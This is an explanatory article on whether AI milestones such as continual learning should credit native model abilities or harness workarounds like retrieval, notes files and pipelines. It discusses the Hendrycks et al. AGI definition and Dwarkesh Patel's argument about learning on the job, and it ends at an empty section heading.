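# Native capabilities versus scaffolded workarounds in judging AI milestones

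## What native and scaffolded capabilities are

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence often choose as a milestone something that current systems cannot do, such as learning from experience after release. Engineers can often get much the same behaviour from a system even though the model itself still lacks the ability. They give the model more text to read, connect it to a search engine, let it keep notes, or write ordinary software that does part of the job. A *native capability* is one that the model exercises through its own internals and the text in front of it. A *scaffolded capability*, or *workaround*, depends on something that people have set up around the model. People disagree about whether a workaround should count towards the milestone.

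### Inside the model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. Its *weights*, which are billions of numbers, determine what it does with the text it receives. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs become useful. The weights store any information the model can give without looking it up. They normally stay the same after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights at all. Providers do release updated versions, but they make the updates centrally, in cycles that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts at weeks to months.

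A model's *context window* holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the reply it is writing. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are word pieces. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives 1 million tokens for the company's recent models, or about a dozen novels. Material in the window can change how well the model does a task. A model shown a few examples of a new pattern will often continue it correctly, which is called *in-context learning*. The model uses its weights to do this but doesn't change them, so it loses what it learned once the text is gone. A bigger window also has a drawback, since accuracy and recall fall as it fills up, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

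### Around the model

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It can produce a request to use a *tool*, such as a web search or a database query, but another program, the *harness*, has to run the tool and put the result into the context window. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) after one of its writers heard many conflicting explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a machine-learning conference. The glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense of "harness" is convenient for separating what belongs to the model from what does not.

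A harness can supply missing knowledge in several ways. With *retrieval* (also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), it searches an outside store and copies relevant passages into the window. A *notes file* is text that a person or the model writes in one session for later sessions to read. In *compaction*, the harness replaces the long history with a summary when the window is filling up, so that work can continue. In *Context engineering* (2026), a guide for developers using Anthropic's models, Isabella He describes the summary as lossy by design and warns that an overly aggressive one can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. A *pipeline* is a harness in which people have fixed the steps, roles or checks for a kind of task in advance.

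| Mechanism | Where the information sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inside the model | Until the developer trains a new version |
| In-context learning | In the context window | Until the session ends or the text drops out |
| Compaction | In a summary inside the window | For the rest of that session |
| Tool results | In the window, copied from other software | Until the session ends or the harness clears them |
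| Retrieval | In an outside store, with passages copied into the window | The store lasts until someone edits it, the copies for a session at most |
| Notes file | In a file that the harness loads into the window | Until a person or the model edits or deletes it |
| Pipeline | In program code | Until an engineer rewrites it |

### Why the weights stay fixed

*Continual learning* means continuing to gain knowledge and skill after deployment without losing what was learned before. Keeping the old knowledge is the hard part, because a neural network spreads its knowledge across one set of weights, and training on something new changes weights that the old knowledge depends on. Researchers have known about the resulting loss, called *catastrophic forgetting*, for more than 35 years, and it remains a problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and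 colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on twenty invented facts, one after another. Afterwards, the model could answer between 1% and 46% of questions about the earlier facts, depending on how they trained it.

Some reasons for freezing the weights would remain even if forgetting were solved. Transformer notes that ill-meaning users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of user feedback. Freezing also helps with testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the present routine as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because users get the same model that evaluators tested, the evaluators' report stays valid until the next version. A model that kept learning from its users might also gradually lose its training to refuse dangerous requests, since that training is stored in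 the same weights as everything else. Finally, a provider can serve many customers from one shared set of weights, which would be more expensive if each customer's copy had changed separately.

### One rule, five ways of holding it

Suppose a company wants an assistant to approve supplier invoices. The written policy fills a page. Everything else is in the heads of two clerks, including this: haulage firms add a fuel surcharge, and the clerks let it through up to 6% of the bill but ring the depot about anything higher. No document mentions the 6%. (The company is imaginary, though most accounts departments will have a rule of the kind.)

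The quickest fix is a long prompt. Someone interviews the clerks and writes twenty pages of rules, which the harness places at the start of every session. The model only has to follow rules that the clerks learned over years and the interviewer put into words. The company could instead fill the prompt with a few thousand past invoices, each with the clerks' decision, and leave out the rules. If the assistant then passes a 5% surcharge and queries a 9% one, the model has found the pattern itself, by in-context learning, though it will have to find it again in each new session.

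If the same past invoices are put in a searchable store, the harness can fetch, say, the ten most similar cases whenever a haulier's bill comes in. The credit is then shared, because the clerks made the decisions, an engineer chose what to index and how to search it, and the model generalises from ten examples at a time. Nothing accumulates unless a person or program adds new decisions to the store. This is roughly why *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes retrieval from memory, which in its sense also requires decisions about what to keep, when to revise it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete.

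With a notes file, the assistant can start with only the one-page policy. When it queries a 5% surcharge, a clerk replies that anything up to 6% is fine. The model writes this in a file, which the harness loads the next morning. Claude Code, a coding agent, already works much like this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model decides what to save, including corrections from the user. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, load at the start of each conversation, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. In the invoice example, the clerk supplied the correction, and the model recognised that it would matter again and recorded it. But the rule is stored only as text in the file, so a different model given the file would have it too, and the assistant would go back to querying 5% surcharges if the file were deleted. The rule isn't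 binding either, since Claude Code's notes are loaded as context, which the model may fail to follow.

An engineer who wants a guarantee will build a pipeline. The model reads the invoice and returns the supplier, the total and the surcharge. Ordinary code then compares the surcharge with 6% and either approves the bill or emails the depot. The engineer learned the rule by asking the clerks, and the model only reads the invoice. The rule holds as long as the model reads the figures correctly, whatever else it does. If the clerks move to 5% without telling the engineer, the code goes on applying 6% until somebody edits it.

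Finally, the company could collect several hundred corrected decisions and have the model trained on them, which is called fine-tuning. If the training works, the assistant passes 5% and queries 9% with nothing about surcharges in its prompt or on its disk. This time the model itself has changed, although people still picked the examples and chose when to train. Under continual learning proper, the clerks' corrections would change the weights during the day's work, with no one preparing a training run. If the limit later drops from 6% to 5%, nobody can open the weights and change the number. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a user's birthday, which has no obvious place in the weights where one could look for it. According to the paper, most deployed agents use outside stores because knowledge in the weights is hard to audit, delete and update.

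A crude way to sort the five is to remove everything except the weights, show the assistant a haulier's invoice, and see whether it still applies the 6% limit. Only the fine-tuned model can pass. This tests whether the rule itself is native, but reveals little about the ability to learn rules. A model that infers the limit from a context window full of old invoices is using a native ability to learn, but it has no native way to keep what it learned.

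### A scale with awkward cases in the middle

These arrangements fit better on a scale than in two categories. Updated weights are at one end and the engineer's pipeline is at the other, with in-context learning, self-written notes and retrieval somewhere between.

Developers can train a model to manage its own notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a system of roughly this type, whose developers fine-tuned a language model to read from and write to a separate memory module. The skill of deciding what to write down is then in the weights, and is as native as the model's grammar. The content of the notes, such as the 6%, is still in the external memory. Whether such a system learns natively therefore depends on whether the question is about the skill or the content.

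Adapters are even harder to classify as native or scaffolded. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*), leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The system then uses *W* + *BA*, with *BA* multiplied by a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting O'Neill and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of the number in *W*. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The company could keep its invoice adapter as a separate file and load it only for the accounts department.

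Specialists disagree about whether an adapter is inside or outside the model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts adapters as external memory, a compromise between text in the window and changes to the original weights. Han and colleagues put them in the same family as the weights. O'Neill and colleagues went further and merged each adapter into the model before training the next, adding it to the weights *W* and storing the sum as the new *W*. After the merge, there is no separate adapter file to remove, but the model computes the same thing as before. Calling the result scaffolded before the merge and native after it therefore reflects only how engineers have stored the numbers.

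Google's Titans design also blurs the line between native and scaffolded capabilities. According to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the larger core model stays frozen.

Where information is stored doesn't determine how long it lasts. Han and colleagues count key-value caches, the intermediate results a model keeps from text it has already processed, as internal memory, but many of these caches are lost when the session ends. A notes file is external and can last for years.

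### Three questions in one

Ask whether the note-taking invoice assistant "counts" as having learned, and three questions run together.

Whether the model itself has the ability depends on how the ability is defined. The model can draw a reusable rule from a correction, but it does not learn continually in its weights, which are the same after a year of corrections as they were on the first day.

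The whole system does the work if the clerks no longer need to correct it, and a finance director may not care which file contains the 6%. Test results for AI agents usually concern the whole system. Anthropic's guide to evaluations states that anyone testing an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

Whether a *stated criterion* resolves, meaning that its conditions have been met, depends on its wording. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, defines continual learning as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after initial training, based on what it encounters in use. The assistant does not meet this definition. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, uses a broader definition that includes memory, agents that revise their own instructions, and changes to the weights, provided that real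 use leaves a lasting change in how the system behaves. The assistant passes under this definition, and more facts about it would not settle the difference because the two results come from different definitions.

People who disagree about workarounds are often answering different questions on this list. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that notes and retrieval cannot replace learning on the job, has called the lack of this ability a "huge huge problem", meaning a bottleneck on the way to truly general intelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, replies that models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. Both can be right, because Patel is describing what general intelligence would need and Mowshowitz is describing the effect that models without continual learning could have on the world.

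## The view that a capability counts only if the model has it unaided

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against counting workarounds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with about the range of mental abilities that a person has. The paper proposes defining it as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores models against that standard from 0% to 100%. It gave the two models it graded 0% for storing new memories.

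### Ten abilities, scored separately

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognition, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly and inferring a shared ability behind each group. CHC has general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and chose ten broad abilities worth 10% each. They test the abilities one by one because a system might complete a general task by using its strengths to avoid something it can't do.

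| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery warranty in a product manual | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
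| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days of other activity | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot the missing wing on an aeroplane | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

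The tests of memory storage are simple. A tester teaches the system a limerick, an invented cipher, or a preference for the Oxford comma. After the system has had 48 hours or a week of other experiences, the tester checks whether it can recite the limerick, use the cipher, or include the commas without a reminder. The tester has to run this check in a new session, so that the context window contains nothing from the lesson, and with external tools switched off.

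These scores are for older models. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only those two in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better, "especially for memory", though he doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. This was a guess, and the gain in memory would come from the harness, when the dispute is over whether such gains count. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society reviewed OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the published evidence does not yet show AGI. The reviewers distinguished abilities that nobody has tested in a comparable way from abilities that a model demonstrably lacks.

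### Two capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortion* for a strength that covers a profound weakness and so hides it. They discuss two cases.

One workaround is to use a long context window in place of memory storage. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the window, and the model will work as though it knew the project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, that it can overload the model's attention, and that it fails on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. GPT-5's larger window did earn it some points, but for reading long documents, which GPT-4 couldn't do because its window was too small.

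Reading a long context is a native capability, but it is still a contortion, because the model uses working memory in place of long-term storage. So "unaided" here means without outside software and also without substituting another of the model's abilities for the one being judged.

The other contortion is using retrieval in place of reliable recall. Models often state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination, and a search tool reduces the problem by giving the model the right passage. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two separate faults. The model cannot reliably access what its weights already hold, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences. They accept that engineers can use retrieval on private documents, but they see this as looking up facts in a database and think it cannot replace the integrated memory that learning requires.

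### The argument and its premises

Hendrycks and colleagues don't set their reasoning out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Cognitive abilities are separable, so a system can lack one of them and still do well on tasks that seem to need it.
2. Performance that depends on a substitute for the missing ability is brittle.
3. The weakest ability limits the whole system.
4. Therefore, anyone who mistakes the substitute for the ability will misjudge when AGI arrives.

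The evidence that abilities are separable comes from people. But *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability the same weight because reasoning tests, which predict a person's other scores well, may not predict an AI system's. That seems right, but their division into ten abilities also rests on human data, so the same doubt ought to apply to it.

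The boundaries between abilities have also changed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition, that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score them as two. If the two scores were averaged, GPT-5 would have received 20% of full marks for memory, which is low but not zero.

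Still, separate tests can locate a fault that a combined test would miss. Khoja (another co-author of the definition) and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when the puzzles are given as text descriptions instead of the original images. The models could evidently do much of the reasoning but had trouble seeing the puzzle. This kind of diagnosis only requires abilities distinct enough to test separately. Another advantage, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, is that the ten areas were set before the results, so a developer cannot pass by choosing a favourable few afterwards.

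Expense is a weak reason to call these workarounds brittle. Prices change, and training a model is also very expensive, yet nobody counts that against the model. The claim that long context breaks down over weeks is much stronger because someone can test it by giving an assistant a month of work and seeing whether it loses track of what it is doing.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) offers a more general version of the check. It defines *capability overstatement* as a case where a system's overall score *S* passes the benchmark's threshold while its score *X* on one specific ability falls below the threshold for that ability. Such scores give no grounds for crediting the system with that ability. But the gap alone doesn't show that *S* will fall sharply when conditions change. An accountant who is bad at mental arithmetic and always uses a spreadsheet has the same kind of gap, and may still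 keep accurate accounts for decades. Tests on larger and less familiar material are needed to show whether long context and retrieval are brittle.

#### Is a mind like an engine?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a mind's weakest ability limits its overall intelligence, and they compare the mind to a high-performance engine. Overall intelligence is the horsepower, the abilities are the parts, and a defective part limits the engine's power however good the others are.

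But their own score doesn't work this way, because it is a plain sum, so a system with no memory storage can reach 90%. They acknowledge this, warn that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati tried to build the weakest-part idea into the arithmetic. He replaced the ordinary average of the *n* ability scores *s* with a generalised mean:

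$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the worst scores, with *p* = 0 giving the geometric mean and *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the three means are 50%, 30% and 18%. When the scores are averaged over the range of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (an earlier total) to 24%.

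These falls are large, but they depend heavily on how one treats a zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of one in a thousand would have given about 31%. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, as on McGrew's earlier list, there would be no zero and the figure would be a little over 50%.

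As outside support, Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence for a memory bottleneck, because a model can attempt each puzzle within one session. An inability to remember earlier sessions therefore can't explain the low scores.

This points to a problem with the engine comparison. An engine with a dead fuel pump doesn't run at all, but a model without memory storage can still translate a letter well. Lacking memory limits the model only on work that requires it, such as learning an accounts department's unwritten rules. Taken literally, the analogy also favours judging the complete system, because engineers measure horsepower at the output shaft. If a turbocharger makes a small engine as powerful as a bigger one, they count the power it adds.

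#### What this does to the date

Khoja and Hiscott's forecast depends heavily on the rule about substitutes. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. No system can get above 90% with a zero for memory storage, so a score above 95% requires somebody to solve it. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and they expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others. They suggest the solution may involve "durable weight updates".

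Counting a good notes file would greatly reduce the largest uncertainty in the forecast. It would also make the forecast too early if the question is when models will have the full set of human abilities. But if the question is when a system will first do what a person with those abilities does, leaving the notes file out could make the forecast too late.

### Does the ban on tools decide the result in advance?

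If a model's weights are fixed and the tester has removed every outside store, then by the new session the phone number no longer exists anywhere the model could find it. The 0% follows from the test's rules, so there is no need to run the test. This objection is correct for any model whose weights stay fixed, because anyone could work out its storage score from a description of the model.

The best reply is that a predictable result can still be true. A doctor testing whether a patient can form new memories has to put the patient's diary out of reach, and the finding is just as real if the doctor expected it. A model could also pass the test under these rules if it stored what it learned from experience in its weights. Tool bans don't generally determine results in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues also ban tools when they test for hallucinations, and models' results vary on that test. According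 to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

Zero is a fair score for the model but a poor guide to a product that includes a memory store. The ban's example of a forbidden tool is internet search, but a search engine could not find a limerick that the tester made up on Tuesday. The ban affects this test only if it also covers notes files and private databases, and its wording leaves graders to decide whether it does.

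Hendrycks and colleagues also apply their rules inconsistently. They allow search for questions on current affairs, such as who is president of the United States. The item is worth only 1%, but a person would answer it from long-term memory, and elsewhere they discount search as a substitute for memory.

Written-out reasoning is another hard case. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which it can work through a problem in text before answering. One could call this a contortion, in which fluent writing makes up for weak logic, or equally say that this is simply how the model reasons. The definition of a contortion doesn't settle the question because it doesn't specify when a strength makes up for a weak ability and when it is part of that ability.

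A deeper objection is that some AGIs might score below 100%, the score Hendrycks and colleagues treat as the mark of AGI, even if every system that scored 100% were an AGI. For example, four programs that are each limited alone might together converse, plan and remember as well as any adult. Disconnecting one to test the others would produce a low score, which would be little evidence of how general the four are together. Todd, by contrast, suspects that even 100% might not be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

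### Why an adapter might count and a database might not

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory system could be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experiences. But an adapter can be stored in a separate file, much like a database, so it is unclear why the adapter should count as real memory and the database should not.

The most likely answer is that an adapter changes how the model processes everything it reads, while a database helps only when a search step finds and fetches something relevant. Suppose a user has taught an assistant to clean up a certain kind of spreadsheet in a certain way. With retrieval, the assistant must look up the instructions before they have any effect, whereas a successful adapter would make it tend to clean up such spreadsheets that way, as a practised person does. This fits the storage tests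 that require a preference to show up unprompted, and the emphasis on integrated memory.

It fits other storage tests badly. A database is close to ideal for reciting a phone number exactly after two days, while adapters have a poor record with even simple facts, as the experiment with twenty invented facts showed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore prefer the adapter for its kind of mechanism rather than its present performance, although their questions test only behaviour. A notes system that applied the right preference every time without a prompt would give the same answers as their ideal adapter, so only the ban on tools could make it fail.

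### A claim about cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their score to measure human-level cognition, and they say that it does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They treat AI that could replace nearly all human labour as separate from AGI, and think it might arrive before or after AGI does. They also don't use profit as a test, because a product can make billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

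Large revenues from scaffolded systems therefore don't count against the view. A 0% score for memory storage also can't show that those systems will fail at work. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes come close to saying that it does, as when they write that amnesia limits the usefulness of current models because they have to relearn the context in every interaction. How serious that limit is depends on the job and on how much of the relearning a harness can take over.

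## The view that notes and retrieval cannot replace learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks a harness can take over very little of the relearning. He claims that models with fixed weights will not do most office jobs, however good their notes are. This claim is about work, so it doesn't depend on the definition of AGI. He first made the case at length in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 post on his Dwarkesh Podcast website.

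### The saxophone pupil

By then Patel had spent, by his estimate, over a hundred hours building small tools for his own production work. He asked models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him a passage at a time. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked, whereas with a model he could only keep rewording the prompt.

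Patel compares this to teaching a child the saxophone. Normally she blows, listens to the sound and adjusts. Now suppose the teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. A second child reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. She fails too, so the teacher improves the instructions for a third. Patel argues that nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions get.

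Models do improve within a session. When Patel co-wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them and showed it the results. That improvement was lost when the session ended. One remedy he considers is compaction, which condenses the session into a summary. He expects it to be brittle outside software, because less of what matters in other fields is already text. Even in software, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out earlier, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

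### The biologist and the dot

Developers could train the missing skill into the weights instead. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, responds to this idea by recounting a dinner conversation. A biologist said AI would struggle with one part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy.

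Patel doesn't dispute this. He objects that somebody would have to build a training process for recognising macrophages on slides prepared the way this particular lab prepares them, then another for the lab's next small task, and so on for each of the hundred or so judgements in a working day. He argues that human labour is valuable because employers don't have to build a training process for every task.

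AI companies buy practice environments, which are programs that set a task, such as building a financial model in Excel, and score the model's attempt. Patel sees this spending as an admission that models are not about to learn on the job, since it would otherwise be pointless. That seems too strong because, as he partly concedes, it makes sense to train a skill everybody needs, like using a browser, once rather than separately for each customer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave him another explanation in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast. Amodei said the aim is to train a model on enough different tasks that it generalises to others, as happened when developers began training on a broad sample of the internet.

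Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. The podcast's episode list quotes him as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." This complaint differs slightly from Patel's, because a model could remember everything and still draw the wrong lesson from it. In that case, neither better notes nor a weight update would help much.

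### The argument, step by step

Patel writes in examples, but they fit together into an argument:

1. Most jobs need a lot of skill that is specific to one workplace.
2. People can't put much of that skill into words.
3. A learner can acquire such skill only through practice that changes the learner.
4. Notes and retrieval leave the model itself unchanged.
5. So models with fixed weights and good notes will not automate most jobs.

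Step 4 is true by definition, if "the model" means the weights. The first three are all open to doubt.

#### How much of a job is local?

People often say that a new employee isn't worth the salary for the first six months, and Patel takes this as a sign of how much people have to learn on the job. But much of what a newcomer learns in that time is information, such as who approves what and which spreadsheet to use. Patel points out that an AI could read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes. There is therefore less *skill* to learn on the job than the six months suggest.

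In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from mid-2026, he concedes more. Many of the tasks that accountants and analysts do are common, and a developer can afford to train a model on them very wastefully because it then sells the result across billions of sessions. He says the question of how much work is left over is more about particular jobs than about AI research, and he thinks plenty is left even in software engineering.

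Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Khurram Javed would expect the remainder to be large everywhere. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If that is right, training in advance can never cover a job completely, but the remainder may still be too small to keep a person employed. In a July review of the forecasting debate, Wiblin (2026) counted the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions. Patel's "most jobs" is a judgement from experience, and reasonable people could put the share much lower.

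#### What does the biologist know?

She could write down some of what she knows about her lab, such as which stain it uses, how thick the slices are, and perhaps that one batch of slides came out badly. If an assistant makes mistakes because it lacks these notes, supplying them would fix the problem without anyone having to invent a new kind of learning.

The tacit part of her skill is that she can probably sort the dots by eye without being able to state the rule she uses. But each time she applies the rule, she leaves a record of it in the slide and her verdict. A few hundred of these records might convey what she can't explain, just as the old invoices showed the clerks' 6% limit. If she learned by checking her guesses against a second stain that picks out macrophages, the results of those checks can go in the folder too.

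So the example depends mainly on cost, and less on tacit skill than it first appears to. The cost is much lower if a model can learn from a folder of her past work without anyone building a training process. Whether a model can do this with slides is an empirical question. Khoja and Hiscott found that models do far better on visual puzzles described in text, which suggests that a model might see the slides badly. That would be a serious obstacle, but the obvious remedy would be better vision.

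A good biologist notices when a new batch looks odd, suspects that her usual judgment no longer applies, and asks someone. The folder would not easily capture this skill, because her past verdicts show what she decided when the rule worked but little about how she knows when it has stopped working.

#### Recordings instead of notes

Suppose the next saxophone pupil received full recordings of every earlier lesson instead of written instructions. She would still play badly, because her lips and fingers have had no practice. The lesson can't be put into words, and her body also has to change. Office work mostly has only the first difficulty. A model also doesn't start each session as a beginner. It is more like an experienced player who fills in for a colleague and has the colleague's pencil marks on the music.

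Patel's own experience of co-writing is good evidence for recordings. The model picked up his taste from his rewrites of its paragraphs, without him describing it. A harness could save those rewrites word for word and load them next time, and nobody would have to put the lesson into words. So someone only needs to be able to show the skill to a model, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to explain it.

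The recordings also have to fit. Patel raises this possibility against himself in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he asks why a model couldn't have the whole six months on the job in its context window. His other essay makes a rough estimate possible, since Patel assumes there that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours, or

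$$1{,}040 \times 2{,}000 \approx 2.1 \text{ million words},$$

which is somewhere near 2.8 million tokens. That is less than three of today's million-token windows, and Transformer notes that Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold 2 million tokens. As far as words go, the six months nearly fit. Video fills the window far faster, so the sum comes out much worse for a video editor. Fitting is also no guarantee of use, because recall gets worse as the window fills.

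One of Patel's replies is that the cache of intermediate results can't grow indefinitely as a model learns from more users. That is a real engineering problem for a provider, but less of one for a single assistant in a single job. Another is that people don't learn this way, which is true but doesn't matter if the work gets done.

His best reply is that compression helps learners generalise. Someone who has to reduce a thousand cases to a habit will tend to find what they have in common, whereas a model that rereads all thousand has to find it again each time and may fail to.

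#### Does practice have to change the learner?

Transformer compares Claude's stored memories to the tattoos in the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and covers himself in clues. The tattoos get him through the day, but reading them never makes him better at anything. Similarly, the argument goes, a model with an external store of notes, however large, still has only the concepts it had at release. In-context learning can combine those concepts in new ways, but on this view only a change to the weights could add new ones.

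This could well be true and still matter little for most office work. A model trained on much of the public internet has already learned a huge number of concepts, and learning an accounts department's habits probably doesn't require any new ones. Telling real macrophages from lookalikes on one lab's slides might require a new concept, if the distinction is fine enough and nothing like it appeared in the training data.

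The argument also overstates how well changing the weights currently works. O'Neill and colleagues changed a model's weights, and it forgot most of the twenty invented facts they had taught it. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. For each additional skill, developers need at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and mark answers. An assistant that updated its weights this inefficiently after every shift would learn almost nothing from a week at work.

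Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data from its experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Patel's view is therefore best read as a claim that models need something like human learning, which would take more than unfreezing the weights.

Some of Patel's critics think current methods could gradually achieve learning on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's June 2025 post that people at work mostly learn by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that developers could train a model the same way, using feedback from colleagues and the model's own assessment of its results. The model would do worse than a person because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less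 from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree, not kind. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use.

Another commenter, who had worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, described developers fine-tuning models on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day. Both routes change the weights, though Greenblatt also thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that simply scaling present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

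### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel argues that AI models must lack something important, because otherwise companies would use them for far more than they do. He calls the usual explanation, that any new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", a comforting excuse. He borrows a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants integrate into an economy immediately. An AI worker should be easier still to take on, because an employer can hire a copy of one that has already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what human-level models would earn.

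When Patel put this to him, Amodei pointed to the adoption of Claude Code. A developer at a large company can install it as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months sooner because large companies have to involve lawyers and arrange access. Both developers have the same model, so its limitations can't explain the delay. But a delay of months can't explain a ten-thousandfold gap, and Amodei doesn't claim that today's models could already do everyone's job.

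The larger weakness in Patel's inference is that we can't tell from low revenue which ability is missing. Revenue would be just as low if models learned well on the job but made too many careless mistakes or couldn't operate a computer reliably. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that something other than learning was the main limit for most useful tasks.

### What Patel has changed his mind about

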